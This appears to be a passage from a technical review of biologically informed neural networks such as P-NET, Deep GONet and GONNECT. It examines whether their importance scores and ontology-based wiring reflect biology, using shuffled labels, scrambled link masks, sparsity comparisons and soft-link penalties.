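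A node with few direct inputs can still receive signals from many nodes further back. Suppose pathway A has three subpathways with 100 different genes each, and pathway B has 30 genes and no subpathways. A has three direct inputs and B has 30, so dividing each score by the number of direct inputs would reduce B's score ten times as much as A's. But signals from 303 nodes reach A, compared with only 30 for B. If the advantage comes from how much information reaches a node, the division penalises the wrong pathway.

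Every node in P-NET's gene layer has exactly three inputs, so neither direct inputs nor reachability can explain differences between genes' importance scores. The wiring can raise a gene's score only through the paths from that gene to the output.

Some developers still correct scores for a node's number of direct links. *Biochemically Constrained Multi‐Omics Integration Reveals Protein–Metabolite Dependencies Across Diseases*, which describes a network of proteins and metabolites, warns that well-connected nodes accumulate inflated scores. It applies two graph-based corrections, one of which uses the number of direct links. Training on control data avoids having to decide in advance which property of the wiring causes the bias.

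### Corrected scores for AR, TP53 and MDM4

Esser-Skala and Fortelny correct a node's score by subtracting its score under shuffled labels:

corrected score = average score with real labels − average score with shuffled labels.

Before subtracting, they put the scores on a common scale by quantile normalisation, which gives the highest score in each set the same value, then the second highest, and so on. The table illustrates the subtraction for three genes. The numbers are invented, but the corrected scores have the signs that Esser-Skala and Fortelny found.

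| Gene | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| TP53 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| MDM4 | 3 | 2 | +1 |

AR is the gene for the androgen receptor, through which male hormones drive prostate cancer. Its corrected score was strongly positive, as expected from this role. MDM4, the gene that P-NET's developers tested in the laboratory, also kept a positive score. TP53 had a high raw score but a negative corrected one, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that its importance in P-NET comes from the network's biases. They add that TP53 has many functions and is known to distort other computational analyses.

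TP53 stood out no more with the real labels than with random ones, but this doesn't mean that the gene is unimportant in prostate cancer. According to *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, researchers shouldn't automatically dismiss a hub's high score as an artefact, because hubs such as p53 (the protein that TP53 encodes) are central to whether a cell survives. When a gene has many links because it matters, subtraction removes part of a real effect.

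Quantile normalisation gives both sets of scores the same values in a different order, so the corrected scores add up to about zero across all the nodes. If some nodes get positive scores, others must get negative ones, even if every node carries real information. A corrected score shows how a node compares with the others in the network, so a negative score is weak grounds for ruling out a gene.

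### Four cancers, one ranking

If the wiring determines the scores, networks trained on different diseases should rank their nodes similarly. Esser-Skala and Fortelny tested this with a public dataset that covers about 410 genes in several cancers. They trained P-NET to distinguish primary from metastatic tumours in lung cancer (1,668 samples), breast cancer (1,337), colorectal cancer (1,007) and prostate cancer (717), using both real and shuffled labels for each cancer.

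| Node scores | Lowest correlation between two cancers | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Corrected | −0.02 | 0.47 |

The raw correlations are a serious problem for anyone who reads P-NET's scores as findings about one disease. A network trained on breast cancer would have produced much of the same ranking as one trained on prostate cancer. Metastasis may involve some of the same genes in every cancer, but similarity due to shared biology should largely remain after the subtraction, and most of the similarity disappeared.

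The drop in correlation is weaker evidence that the corrected scores describe each cancer correctly. Suppose a raw score is the sum of a part common to all cancers and a part that differs between them. If the common part makes up 70% of the variance, the raw scores of two cancers have a correlation of 0.7, and subtracting the common part reduces it to zero. This happens whether the remaining 30% reflects biology or chance. Averaging over 51 networks removes most of the random variation due to the seeds, but not the variation due to which patients are in the dataset. A stronger test would be to train networks on two separate groups of patients with the same cancer and check whether their corrected scores agree.

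### What the correction cannot repair

Subtraction fails for nodes that score high in any network because of their position. In Fortelny and Bock's T-cell network, the T-cell receptor is the output node and sits at the top with the signalling protein ZAP70. Both received the highest possible scores with the real data and with the uniform inputs, so neither appeared among the nodes with significant differences, even though the experiment stimulated the receptor.

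Averaging scores across runs or subtracting control scores also can't determine how much of a shared gene's effect belongs to each of its pathways. If half of the runs assign the effect to one pathway and half to the other, the average divides it equally, whatever the true split. The student networks in *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* lacked information that a shuffled-label control would not have supplied. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same distinction more generally: repeated runs and statistical corrections deal with estimation error, but they can't distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. Passing a test against a randomised network is also a low bar.

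Both of Esser-Skala and Fortelny's controls also keep the ontology's links in place, so they can't show whether those links are correct or useful. Researchers have to randomise the wiring itself to test that, as in *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025).

### How often researchers use these controls

Esser-Skala and Fortelny examined 25 published models in this field in addition to P-NET. Only BIOS had been trained in replicates, and only DTox had been compared with networks trained on shuffled labels. DTox runs could still disagree almost completely, so a model that has a control for the wiring also needs repeated training.

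Later developers have adopted repeated training more readily than controls for wiring. Selby and colleagues describe DeepBINN, which gives each pathway its own small network and compares pathway ranks across random starts to find a robust set. *From Black Box to Biological Insight*, which introduces a lung-cancer model masked with Reactome pathways, measures stability as the average rank correlation between pathway scores from five cross-validation folds. This test is somewhat harder because the patients also differ between folds, but any two training sets still share three quarters of their cases. Both methods keep the same wiring in every run, so a pathway that scores high because of its links will look stable. P-NET's scores were consistent across runs even when the labels were random.

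Zhou, Guo and He (2026) used repeated runs only to measure accuracy. In *TF-GateNet*, they trained a successor to P-NET ten times on the same prostate data and report an AUC of 0.954 with a standard deviation of 0.005. This is good evidence that the accuracy is stable, but it doesn't show that the node importance scores are, because the 50 retrained P-NETs were also about equally accurate and their scores still differed.

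Shuffling the labels can provide a significance test if it is repeated enough times. *PathIntegrate*, a pathway method that doesn't use neural networks, shuffles them 10,000 times. A pathway's p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which it scores at least as high as it did with the real labels, and the method then corrects this for the number of pathways tested. For a deep network, each shuffle requires another training run. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.02, and about 60 of P-NET's roughly 3,000 pathways would reach it by chance.

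## Whether the content of the ontology matters

Shuffling the labels leaves the ontology's links unchanged, so to test whether the links contribute anything, researchers scramble them, retrain the network and compare its accuracy with the original's. The scrambled network should do worse if the original predicts well because of the biology built into it, but just as well if the original predicts well only because it has few links, and therefore few weights to fit.

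### Two ways to scramble a link mask

Suppose three pathways contain two genes each:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 | Gene 3 | Gene 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pathway B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Pathway C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A loose shuffle draws two random genes for each pathway. Every pathway still has two genes, so the mask keeps its six links and is as sparse as before. But gene 1, which belonged to all three pathways, now belongs to 1.5 on average, like any other gene. In one shuffle out of eight, it belongs to none.

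A strict shuffle also preserves the number of pathways each gene belongs to. It repeatedly picks two links, such as A–gene 2 and B–gene 3, and swaps their genes to give A–gene 3 and B–gene 2. Gene 1 stays in all three pathways.

A gene with many links has many routes to the output. The loose shuffle removes that advantage along with the biological content, so the loss of either could explain a change in accuracy. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same problem in networks wired like a brain. The real wiring can look useful when it isn't if the random comparison network doesn't keep each node's number of links, or if the starting weights are adapted to the real wiring. The study's conclusion changed as its controls became stricter.

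### Fifteen published models

In *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025), Caranzano, Pancotti and colleagues scrambled the pathways of 15 of the 20 published models listed in their overview. They left out the other five because two had no usable code and three lacked the data needed to make predictions, although in one place they describe all 20 as having public code.

They trained each model 20 times with real pathways and 20 times with scrambled ones, each time on a random 80% of the data. Both versions used settings tuned for the real pathways, which if anything favours the real ones. They used the loose kind of shuffle. In PathDNN, which predicts responses to drugs, the median gene belongs to only 3 pathways, but the average is 8.4 because a few genes belong to very many. After a loose shuffle, a typical gene belongs to about eight.

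The table gives average scores on test data. The C-index is the share of comparable patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly, and R² is the share of the variation in the outcome that the model explains. Some models also have links between pathways, which the researchers scrambled either alone or together with the gene links.

| Model | Measure | Real pathways | Scrambled pathways | Standard deviation (real) |
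|---|---|---|---|---|
| PathDNN | R² | 0.801 | 0.806 | 0.007 |
| MPVNN | C-index | 0.632 | 0.645 | 0.081 |
| DeepKEGG | AUC | 0.892 | 0.897 | 0.088 |
| PASNet | AUC | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.067 |
| Cox-PASNet | C-index | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.002 |
| MiNet | C-index | 0.650 | 0.652 | 0.020 |
| MultiScaleNN | Accuracy | 0.660 | 0.659 | 0.013 |
| P-NET | AUC | 0.899 | 0.896 (gene links), 0.887 (pathway links), 0.892 (both) | 0.021 |
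| PathCNN | AUC | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.011 |
| PathGNN | AUC | 0.693 | 0.687 | 0.067 |
| BINN | Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.958 (gene links), 0.937 (both) | 0.023 |
| PINNet | AUC | 0.974 | 0.974 | 0.062 |
| AutoSurv | C-index | 0.734 | 0.732 | 0.048 |
| GraphPath | Accuracy | 0.867 | 0.878 (pathway links) | 0.026 |
| Pathformer | F1 | 0.609 | 0.614 (gene links), 0.587 (both) | 0.077 |

No model did significantly better with real pathways. PathDNN, MPVNN and DeepKEGG did significantly better with scrambled ones.

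These three results are weak evidence that scrambling helps. PathDNN's gain was only 0.005, and the more even spread of links could account for it. DeepKEGG's gain came mostly from bladder cancer, one of its six cancers, where the AUC rose from 0.951 to 0.973. Scrambling MPVNN's single signalling pathway raised the C-index by 0.095 for colorectal cancer but lowered it by 0.112 for liver cancer. The 20 runs of a model also draw on the same patients, so a test that treats them as independent finds significant differences too easily.

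It is therefore more telling that no model showed a significant benefit from real pathways. But some comparisons had little chance of showing one. PASNet, with an AUC of 0.600, was barely better than guessing, and PINNet, at 0.974, had almost no room to improve. Many datasets contained only a few hundred cases.

Because a single shuffle might produce an unusually good network, Caranzano and colleagues made 30 shuffles for each of five models (PINNet, BINN, DeepKEGG, PathCNN and PASNet) and trained each shuffled network 20 times. The original shuffles were typical. The check did not cover MPVNN or PathDNN, and it covered DeepKEGG only on the liver-cancer data.

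They also tested whether a few very predictive genes might hide the pathways' contribution, by removing the most predictive features step by step and comparing the two versions again. They found no significant difference at any stage.

### Sparsity as the rival explanation

If networks with real and scrambled ontology links do equally well, the cause could be something they share, such as sparsity. To show that sparsity helps, researchers also have to compare networks with different numbers of links.

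Caranzano and colleagues randomly removed between 60% and 99% of all possible links in the same five models. Real pathways typically leave out 97 to 99%. In BINN and DeepKEGG, the best random level did significantly better than the real pathways, and in the other three models there was no significant difference. The researchers picked the best level after seeing the test results, which inflates its results. They advise developers to tune sparsity on validation data instead of using the pathway database's level.

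The earlier study *Large sample size and nonlinear sparse models outline epistatic effects* (Verplaetse, Passemiers and colleagues, 2023) gives a clearer comparison with a dense network. The researchers predicted inflammatory bowel disease from the genetic variants of 3,318 patients and 480 healthy people. A small network, identical for every gene, condensed the variants in each of 23,177 genes into one number. The researchers then tried different ways of connecting these numbers to the output.

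| Connection from genes to output | Trainable parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, without a hidden layer | 24,379 | 0.753 |
| Through a dense hidden layer | 6,515,063 | 0.743 |
| Through KEGG pathways, one per gene | 25,503 | 0.758 |
| Through KEGG pathways, all functions linear | 25,503 | 0.717 |
| Through random groups, one per gene | 25,503 | 0.759 |
| Through random groups, a quarter of genes left out | 19,708 | 0.760 |

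The real groupings in KEGG, a widely used pathway database, did no better than random ones, and both did better than the dense layer. The researchers also tried two methods of learning the links during training, and both gave lower accuracy than random links. They suspect that learning the links gave the network another way to overfit. Averaging the predictions of 100 randomly wired networks raised the AUC to between 0.774 and 0.776.

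Verplaetse and colleagues conclude that the degree of sparsity matters more than the arrangement of the links. The arrangement may also have made no difference because the pathway layer added so little. Without that layer, the AUC was already 0.753 (first row of the table), and including it added only 0.005, which is less than the variation between runs. Most of the gain over the linear network came from non-linear processing within each gene. No arrangement of pathways could have raised the AUC much further unless the data contained interactions between genes that the networks could learn.

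When each gene adds a separate effect to the outcome, almost any wiring that connects every gene to the output can represent the result. The wiring matters more when genes interact, because some node must receive input from all the interacting genes. P-NET's developers found in simulations that their network is biased toward additive signals over interactions, so an ontology's groupings may often add little to accuracy.

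Sparsity also complicates claims that pathway knowledge makes networks perform better. According to Selby and colleagues, PINNet, which predicts Alzheimer's disease, outperformed dense networks both when built from the Gene Ontology and when built from KEGG. The scrambled version does just as well as the real one, so, as with P-NET, the comparison with dense networks can't show that the content helped.

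### Equal accuracy and unequal explanations

*Sparsity is All You Need* also argues that real pathways bring no clear advantage for interpretation. It compares which input features four models rely on when built with real pathways and when built with scrambled ones. DeepKEGG's top 100 features included 21 known to be related to tumours when the model used real pathways, and 20 when it used scrambled ones. In both versions of PINNet, known Alzheimer's genes scored significantly higher than other genes (p < 0.001). The correlation between the real and scrambled versions' rankings was 0.40 for PASNet and 0.56 for BINN.

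This is good evidence that a network doesn't need real pathways to find relevant genes. Any network can use a gene that differs between patients and healthy people, as long as it receives that gene as input. But the correlations for PASNet and BINN are hard to interpret without knowing how well two trainings of the same real network agree. Scrambling had an effect only if that agreement is higher than about 0.56, and a figure of 0.95 would mean the effect was large.

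The comparison covers only the inputs, but developers build ontology-shaped networks for their named hidden nodes. After scrambling, a node labelled "mismatch repair" receives a random set of genes, so a biologist can't learn anything about mismatch repair from its importance score. Even if the real and scrambled networks made the same predictions and assigned every gene the same total effect, only the real one would have nodes whose names describe their inputs. Caranzano and colleagues left out PathCNN because its explanations point to whole pathways, and the scrambled pathways no longer correspond to anything in biology.

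Their results do remove one argument for trusting the names of the nodes. If meaningless groups of genes give the same accuracy, high accuracy can't be evidence that the node called "mismatch repair" measures mismatch repair, though developers sometimes take it as a sign that a network has captured how the cell works.

A test of the nodes would have to use something other than accuracy. For example, researchers could choose some drug combinations from the top-ranked nodes of a real network, as Kuenzi and colleagues did with DrugCell, and others from a scrambled network with the same labels, then compare their success rates.

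### Where real wiring did better

Selby and colleagues report that Pedersen and colleagues (2023) found that randomly connected networks of comparable size performed clearly worse than P-NET. This conflicts with the P-NET result in the table, where scrambling the links lowered AUC by at most 0.012. A random network of comparable size may not preserve each pathway's number of links, let alone each gene's, so differences in the shuffle may explain part of the conflict. Pedersen and colleagues also found that how they combined the different kinds of molecular data mattered more than whether the links were real.

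EMOGI, a network that predicts which genes contribute to cancer, passed a stricter test. Its developers gradually scrambled its graph of protein interactions while keeping each protein's number of links the same. Performance declined substantially, according to *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (Coşkun, Siegl and colleagues, 2025).

EMOGI classifies genes rather than predicting a patient's disease. A gene that interacts with many known cancer genes is more likely to be a cancer gene itself, so the graph provides direct evidence for the classification. Some of this advantage may reflect research habits, since biologists who study one cancer gene often test its interactions with others. A strict shuffle preserves each gene's number of links, but it doesn't separate links that exist because of biology from links that researchers found because they looked there.

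Real wiring also helped in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026), which used a network that copies a fruit fly's nerve connections to control the movements of a fly's body. In sharp turns, the orientation error was 8.29 with the real connections and 13.55 after a strict shuffle. A fly's brain evolved to control that body, so its wiring suits the task. An ontology is a catalogue written for biologists, and the way it was compiled doesn't make its structure suitable for predicting whether a tumour will spread.

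### Damaged knowledge graphs

Coşkun and colleagues studied graph neural networks, which repeatedly mix each gene's value with those of its neighbours in a graph of known interactions. They took two recent models that identify cancer subtypes from molecular data, Li24 and MPK-GNN, and damaged their graphs by deleting links, adding false ones or, for Li24, changing link strengths.

Deleting links from the graphs used by Li24 and MPK-GNN hardly affected accuracy. Even with every link gone, the largest drop was 1.4%, in one version of Li24. Adding false links also made little difference in most versions, but the accuracy of one version of MPK-GNN fell sharply when false links reached 1.6 times the number of real ones. Logistic regression, which used no graph, outperformed both models with their intact graphs.

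Li24's developers reported that it outperformed an ordinary neural network by more than five percentage points. That network had three hidden layers, whereas the ordinary network within Li24 has two. When Coşkun and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers, it did about as well as Li24. They think the original advantage, particularly on the breast-cancer data, probably came from the difference in layers and not from the graph.

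A test of whether such models can use a graph at all relied on synthetic data in which the graph was certain to help. The data had 32 features in two groups of 16, and the graph linked each feature to all the others in its group. In each example, one group's values came from an "active" distribution and the other's from an "inactive" one, and the task was to identify the active group. The two distributions overlapped by about 90%, so a single feature was very weak evidence. A model that uses the groups can average the 16 values in each, which reduces the random variation to a quarter.

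Here the knowledge helped. Every model that used the groups beat every model that didn't, and even logistic regression on the two group averages was enough. Damage to the graph now had clear effects on the two graph networks, an ordinary one (GCN) and one that learns how much attention to pay to each neighbour (GATv2):

| Damage to the graph | Effect |
|---|---|
| Deleting up to 30% of links | Almost none |
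| Deleting 90% of links | GATv2 still 2.6% better than an ordinary network; GCN worse |
| Adding up to 40% false links | Almost none |
| Adding 80% or more false links | Both no better than guessing |
| Cutting off two features completely | GCN worse than an ordinary network |
| Moving three of 16 features to the wrong group | GCN worse than an ordinary network |

Missing links at worst made the graph networks behave much like ordinary ones, but large numbers of false links stopped them from learning. False links between the two groups mix each feature with values from the wrong group until all the features look alike. Errors concentrated on particular features did more harm than the same kind of error scattered at random.

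If a model predicts equally well however badly its graph is damaged, it is therefore probably not using the graph. On the artificial data, a graph that matched the task perfectly improved predictions, so true and relevant knowledge can help. But knowledge can be true without being relevant. Coşkun and colleagues describe an earlier analysis which found that a gene's activity can be predicted well from its neighbours in STRING, a database of protein interactions. STRING was one of MPK-GNN's sources, but it didn't help to identify cancer subtypes.

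### Missing genes, well-studied genes and retired terms

Networks built on real pathways may perform no better than networks built on random ones because pathways don't matter for the task or because the databases describe them too poorly. Caranzano and colleagues suggest several shortcomings in the databases, including missing genes and a single fixed description of pathways that change with cell state and disease.

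In the bowel-disease study, about two thirds of the genes (15,219 of 23,177) had no KEGG pathway, and Verplaetse and colleagues connected them all to a single placeholder node with no biological meaning. The study was therefore a weak test of what complete pathways could contribute.

Missing annotations also make the loose shuffle a less fair comparison. The main connected part of PINNet's pathway graph includes fewer than 2,800 of its 8,922 genes. If a shuffle spreads the graph's 7,095 links over all the genes, it will connect about 4,900 genes. The shuffled pathway layer then no longer reflects the biology but receives input from more genes, and the two effects may cancel out. A strict shuffle avoids this because genes without links stay unlinked.

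The Gene Ontology covers more human genes than KEGG does, but its coverage is uneven. According to *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026*, only 47% of human protein-coding genes have a reviewed annotation in each of its three branches. In plants, an average of 43% of genes have at least one annotation. A network for a crop would have to leave out more than half of the genes or attach them to placeholders.

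Other genes have a great many annotations. This may be partly because researchers have studied them more, as with the hubs of a signalling network. Li24's graph explicitly reflects research effort, since the strength of a link between two genes is the number of publications that support it. When Coşkun and colleagues added random noise to these strengths, one version of the model became slightly more accurate.

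Most annotations also omit the direction of an effect. The Gene Ontology Consortium has begun to record causal models, which state whether one gene's product activates or inhibits another's. By July 2025 it had 907 such models for humans. They covered 1,606 gene products, which is too few to wire a network for the whole genome.

The ontology also changes from one release to the next. Between November 2022 and July 2025, editors removed 2,600 terms from the biological process branch, which DrugCell uses, and added 306. The removed terms were about 9% of the branch. The ontology as a whole then shrank by a net 4% in eleven months, from 39,906 terms to 38,560 in Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) and 38,263 in the notice for the June release, *Important* (2026).

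Editors remove many terms because they are redundant or imprecise, not because experiments have refuted them. For example, they retired the process "DNA methylation on cytosine" because a molecular function already described the same reaction, and moved many of its genes to a more informative process. A network built before that change has a node for a term that is no longer in the ontology, and a network built afterwards groups the same genes differently. The Consortium asks researchers to state which release they used so that others can reproduce their analyses.

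## Networks that may add links the ontology lacks

A strict link mask deletes every connection missing from the ontology, including real ones that biologists haven't recorded yet. Some designers instead keep the named nodes, allow every link between neighbouring layers, and add a penalty to the loss for using those the ontology lacks. With these soft links, the network can learn a connection missing from the ontology if the gain in accuracy is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

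### Deep GONet's penalty

*Deep GONet* (Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues, 2021) uses soft links to detect cancer from gene activity. Its main dataset has 22,309 tissue samples, 66% of them cancerous. A microarray, a chip with 54,675 short pieces of DNA called probes, measured the gene activity in each sample. A third of the probes have no annotation in the Gene Ontology, so a strictly masked network would leave them out.

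Deep GONet's six hidden layers correspond to six levels of the ontology's biological process branch, with 1,574 specific terms in the first layer and 90 general ones in the last. Training minimises

prediction error + α·Σₗ ‖W⁽ˡ⁾ ⊙ (1 − C⁽ˡ⁾)‖²,

where W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights into layer l, C⁽ˡ⁾ is the link mask and α sets the penalty's strength. The matrix 1 − C⁽ˡ⁾ has a 1 wherever the ontology has no link, so the penalty adds up the squares of the undocumented weights and ignores the documented ones.

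In the four-gene network for DNA repair, the undocumented weights were 0.3, −0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. Their squares add up to 1.10, so with α = 0.01 the penalty adds 0.011 to the loss. With α = 0, Deep GONet is an ordinary dense network, and a very large α should make it behave like a strictly masked one. About 48,000 (0.05%) of Deep GONet's 90.1 million links are in the ontology.

### Varying the strength

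Bourgeais and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starting weights at each of several penalty strengths between 0 and 10. They then compared the average absolute weights of documented and undocumented links.

| α | Accuracy | Documented weight ÷ undocumented weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.945 | Below 10 |
| 0.00001 | 0.945 | Below 10 |
| 0.01 | About 0.92 | About 1,000 |
| 0.1 | About 0.9 in some runs, 0.66 in others | Between 1,000 and 10,000 |
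| 10 | 0.66 | About 10,000 |

A model that calls every sample cancerous gets an accuracy of 0.66. The ratio stayed at 1 at every strength of an ordinary squared or absolute penalty on all the weights, so penalising all weights alike doesn't make a network follow the ontology.

Bourgeais and colleagues chose α = 0.01 as a good compromise and analysed one network trained at that strength. Its accuracy on the 4,462 test samples was 0.925, compared with 0.951 for a plain network with three hidden layers. That is about 335 errors instead of 219, though Bourgeais and colleagues call such results similar. On a second dataset, with 11 types of cancer and some normal tissue, Deep GONet did slightly better than the plain network (0.970 against 0.962).

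Despite the ratio of 1,000, the undocumented links may still matter collectively, because they outnumber documented ones by about 2,000 to one in the first layer. If the ratio holds there, the undocumented weights add up to about twice as much as the documented ones.

A squared penalty encourages this pattern. Suppose 890 probes always rise and fall together. A node can respond to them through one link with a weight of 8.9 or through 890 links with weights of 0.01. The effect on the node is the same, but the sum of squares is 79 for the single link and 0.089 for the 890 weak ones.

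### Are the undocumented links necessary?

At α = 10, the weights on undocumented links were almost zero and the network learned nothing. Bourgeais and colleagues conclude that accurate predictions require some undocumented links. But strictly masked networks such as DCell and P-NET learn without them, so something else must explain why this network failed to learn.

The other results in the sweep suggest that training failed. At α = 0.1, networks with the same links and the same loss either reached about 0.9 or learned nothing, depending on their random starting weights. Training with the ordinary squared penalty, which ignores the ontology, also became unstable at this strength and collapsed at higher ones. The comparison is imperfect because the ordinary penalty shrinks the documented weights too, and at a high enough strength it would stop any network from learning.

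The starting weights are a plausible cause. Bourgeais and colleagues used a standard method that gives a node smaller starting weights the more inputs it has. Each first-layer node has 54,675 inputs, but the median term has only eight annotated probes. If a strong penalty removes the other links early in training, the signal into such a node falls to about √(8/54,675), or one eightieth, of its intended size. The signal shrinks again in each later layer, where a node has on average only one or two documented inputs. Too little of it may then reach the output for training to strengthen the remaining links.

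The mathematics of the penalty also counts against the conclusion. As in the earlier examples, rescaling a node leaves the output unchanged. If we divide all the first-layer weights of the four-gene network by 10 and multiply the second-layer weights by 10, every prediction stays the same, but the penalty falls from 1.10 to 0.011. Deep GONet's penalty doesn't cover the links into the output node, so larger weights there can make up for smaller ones in all six hidden layers. In principle, then, a network can rely on undocumented links to any extent with almost no penalty, even at α = 10. Training in small steps is unlikely to reach such extreme weights, which is presumably why the penalty works in practice. A designer could prevent this rescaling by fixing the total size of each node's incoming weights, so that the penalty depends on the share that is undocumented.

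Undocumented links may still be useful in Deep GONet, because its documented network is unusually sparse. It has no placeholder nodes, so it omits any link that skips a level. Probes connect only to the first hidden layer, so a probe annotated only to a more general term has no documented path to the output. A fair test of their usefulness would remove the undocumented links before training and choose initial weights that suit the remaining links.

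### Which genes drive a named node

Bourgeais and colleagues checked whether the first-layer nodes still respond to the genes of the terms they are named after. For each of the 1,574 terms, they left the term's own probes unchanged and set all others to zero, the average value in their standardised data. They ran all the modified test samples through the network and recorded each node's average value. A node passes if its own term's probes activate it more than any other term's.

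| Response to the node's own probes | Nodes |
|---|---|
| Strongest of all 1,574 sets | 850 |
| Second to sixteenth strongest | 121 |
| None | 603 |

Of the 603 nodes in the last row, 591 did not respond to any set of probes, and most of these contributed little to the predictions. Among the roughly 1,000 most important nodes, the large majority passed. A node's importance is its score under layerwise relevance propagation, which divides the output among the nodes of each layer in proportion to what they pass on.

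Every set in the check contains only annotated probes, so the unannotated third of the data stays at zero throughout. A node can therefore pass even if most of its input normally comes from unannotated probes.

Soft links can outweigh a node's documented links, as happened with the node for GO:0071644, a term for the suppression of a signalling protein called chemokine ligand 4. The node was the 15th most important in its layer but did not respond to its own two probes, whose links had weights of 0.1 and 0.04. Of the 1,000 strongest undocumented links from the input layer, 890 led to this node, each with a weight of about 0.01. They add up to about 8.9, compared with 0.14 for the documented links, so the ontology accounts for less than 2% of the total weight.

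Strong undocumented links to such nodes came mainly from probes without annotation. Bourgeais and colleagues infer that the network repurposes these nodes to carry information that has no other route. A researcher who read only the ranking would conclude that chemokine ligand 4 is important for detecting cancer. Bourgeais and colleagues suggest that biologists could study the probes that share a node for clues to their functions.

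Bourgeais and colleagues also grouped the correctly identified cancers by their node values. In the first layer, cancers of the same tissue tended to group together, while in the last three layers the groups mixed tissues. This fits an ontology that runs from specific to general terms, but as they acknowledge, deep networks commonly move from specific to general patterns. The grouping is therefore weak evidence that the nodes represent the terms they are named after.

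### Soft links in GONNECT

*From Latent to Blatant Space* (Lieftinck, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compares soft links with several alternatives in one design, an autoencoder called GONNECT. Its encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the input from them. Lieftinck trained it on the activity of 1,000 genes in 9,797 tumours of 32 types. The ontology can shape the encoder, the decoder or both. If it shapes only one, the other is an ordinary dense network.

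After merging terms with few links, Lieftinck was left with 623 terms and 2,369 placeholders. For the soft-link version, training minimises

reconstruction error + (α/m)·Σⱼ ‖W⁽ʲ⁾ ⊙ (1 − M⁽ʲ⁾)‖₁,

where M⁽ʲ⁾ is the link mask of layer j and m is the number of soft links. The symbol ‖·‖₁ stands for the sum of absolute values. Under this penalty, 890 links of 0.01 cost as much as one link of 8.9, so spreading an effect over many weak links no longer saves anything. Lieftinck chose it so that a few soft links could become strong while most stayed near zero.

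The thesis uses α = 1,000, compared with 0.01 in Deep GONet, but each unit of weight adds only about 0.0003 to the loss because there are about 3.5 million soft links. At α = 100, many weak soft links became active and the documented links lost strength. At α = 10,000, only one soft link remained active, making GONNECT practically equivalent to the strict version. GONNECT reconstructed the data less well at this setting but didn't collapse, which is further evidence that Deep GONet's failure at high α came from its training.

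Lieftinck trained each version five times. The randomised version applies a strict shuffle to the documented links.

| Version | Reconstruction | Separation of cancer types in the compressed data |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Encoder about equal to the dense network, decoder worse | Below the soft-link version |
| Soft links | Lowest error of all versions | Best of the three ontology-shaped versions; the decoder also beats the dense network |
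| Randomised | Higher error than the strict version in every arrangement | Slightly better than the strict version, but varies more between runs |
| Fully connected | Reference | Reference |

The strict encoder matched the dense network with about 10,000 adjustable weights instead of 3 million. Lieftinck points out that its dense decoder may be part of the reason, since a powerful decoder can make up for a poor encoder. The randomised encoder was also about as accurate as the dense network, so the biological content can't have mattered much to that result. Real wiring did reduce the reconstruction error somewhat, unlike in most of the models whose pathways Caranzano and colleagues scrambled. An ontology may help more with reconstructing gene activity than with predicting a diagnosis, because the activity of genes in the same process often rises and falls together. In *Gene Ontology-Guided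 Hierarchical Spatial Gene Expression Prediction from Histopathology Images* (2026), which also predicts gene activity, the real hierarchy beat a random one by 0.027 in average correlation over nine datasets.

Soft links also made some versions much faster to train. When the ontology shaped both the encoder and the decoder, training took over 22 hours with strict links and just over three with soft links. A dense network took nine minutes. GONNECT stores the full weight matrices and their masks, so it doesn't get SparseGO's savings. Lieftinck also suspects that the placeholders, whose weights the program resets to 1 after every step, disrupt training.

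### The 174 active links

Only 174 soft links, or 0.005%, ended with an absolute weight above 0.01, the thesis's threshold for an active link. This suggests that the ontology needs few additions to match a dense network, but the count depends on the threshold. About 96% of the soft links had weights below 0.001, which leaves roughly 140,000 between 0.001 and 0.01. Together these weak links could matter, as they did in Deep GONet. Setting them all to zero and measuring the reconstruction error again would show whether they do.

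The active links clustered around particular nodes. Most of the ten strongest links from genes (in one passage of the thesis, all ten) led to a single node, named after a process that breaks down faulty proteins in the cell. Only one gene in the dataset was annotated to that process. In the decoder, one node took part in more than half of the ten strongest links, and it had started with four incoming links. Both nodes also had active soft links to other terms, so they acted as hubs, collecting signals and passing them on.

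Some of the genes newly linked to the protein-breakdown node fit its name. One helps proteins refold, and two others take part in the cell's response to stress or misfolded proteins. Others have roles in cholesterol transport, insulin sensitivity or fibril formation, which have no obvious connection to protein breakdown.

Deep GONet's diverted node had two documented probes, so in both networks soft links gathered where the ontology provided little input. This is to be expected, because a node with one annotated gene carries little information, and replacing that information reduces the network's accuracy only slightly. The node's documented outgoing links are not penalised, so a signal that enters through soft links can pass on without further penalty. Lieftinck leaves open whether the hubs reflect biology or a general tendency of such networks. Adding soft links to the randomised version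 would help settle this, because hubs that also formed on its sparsely connected nodes could not be biological discoveries.

One soft link, which joined a term for the process by which cells detach and become mobile to the term "tissue development", has better support. The Gene Ontology relates these two terms, but Lieftinck had removed the relation while preparing the network, which keeps only "is a" links. Training therefore recovered a true link that was missing from the network. One success among 174 links could be luck, and a stronger test would hide many known links and count how many training recovers. Many of the other active links involved terms related to cancer, perhaps because every training sample was a tumour.

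Lieftinck also tested whether individual nodes distinguished cancer types. In the encoder, the node for cholesterol metabolism distinguished liver and adrenal cancers, and nodes related to nerve cells distinguished brain tumours, as biologists would expect. Other expected matches failed. For example, the node for organising the material between cells stood out in only one of the two cancers where it was expected to, pancreatic cancer and sarcoma. The decoder's nodes were less specific, and closely related terms showed nearly the same pattern because the decoder has to reconstruct them all from one common ancestor.

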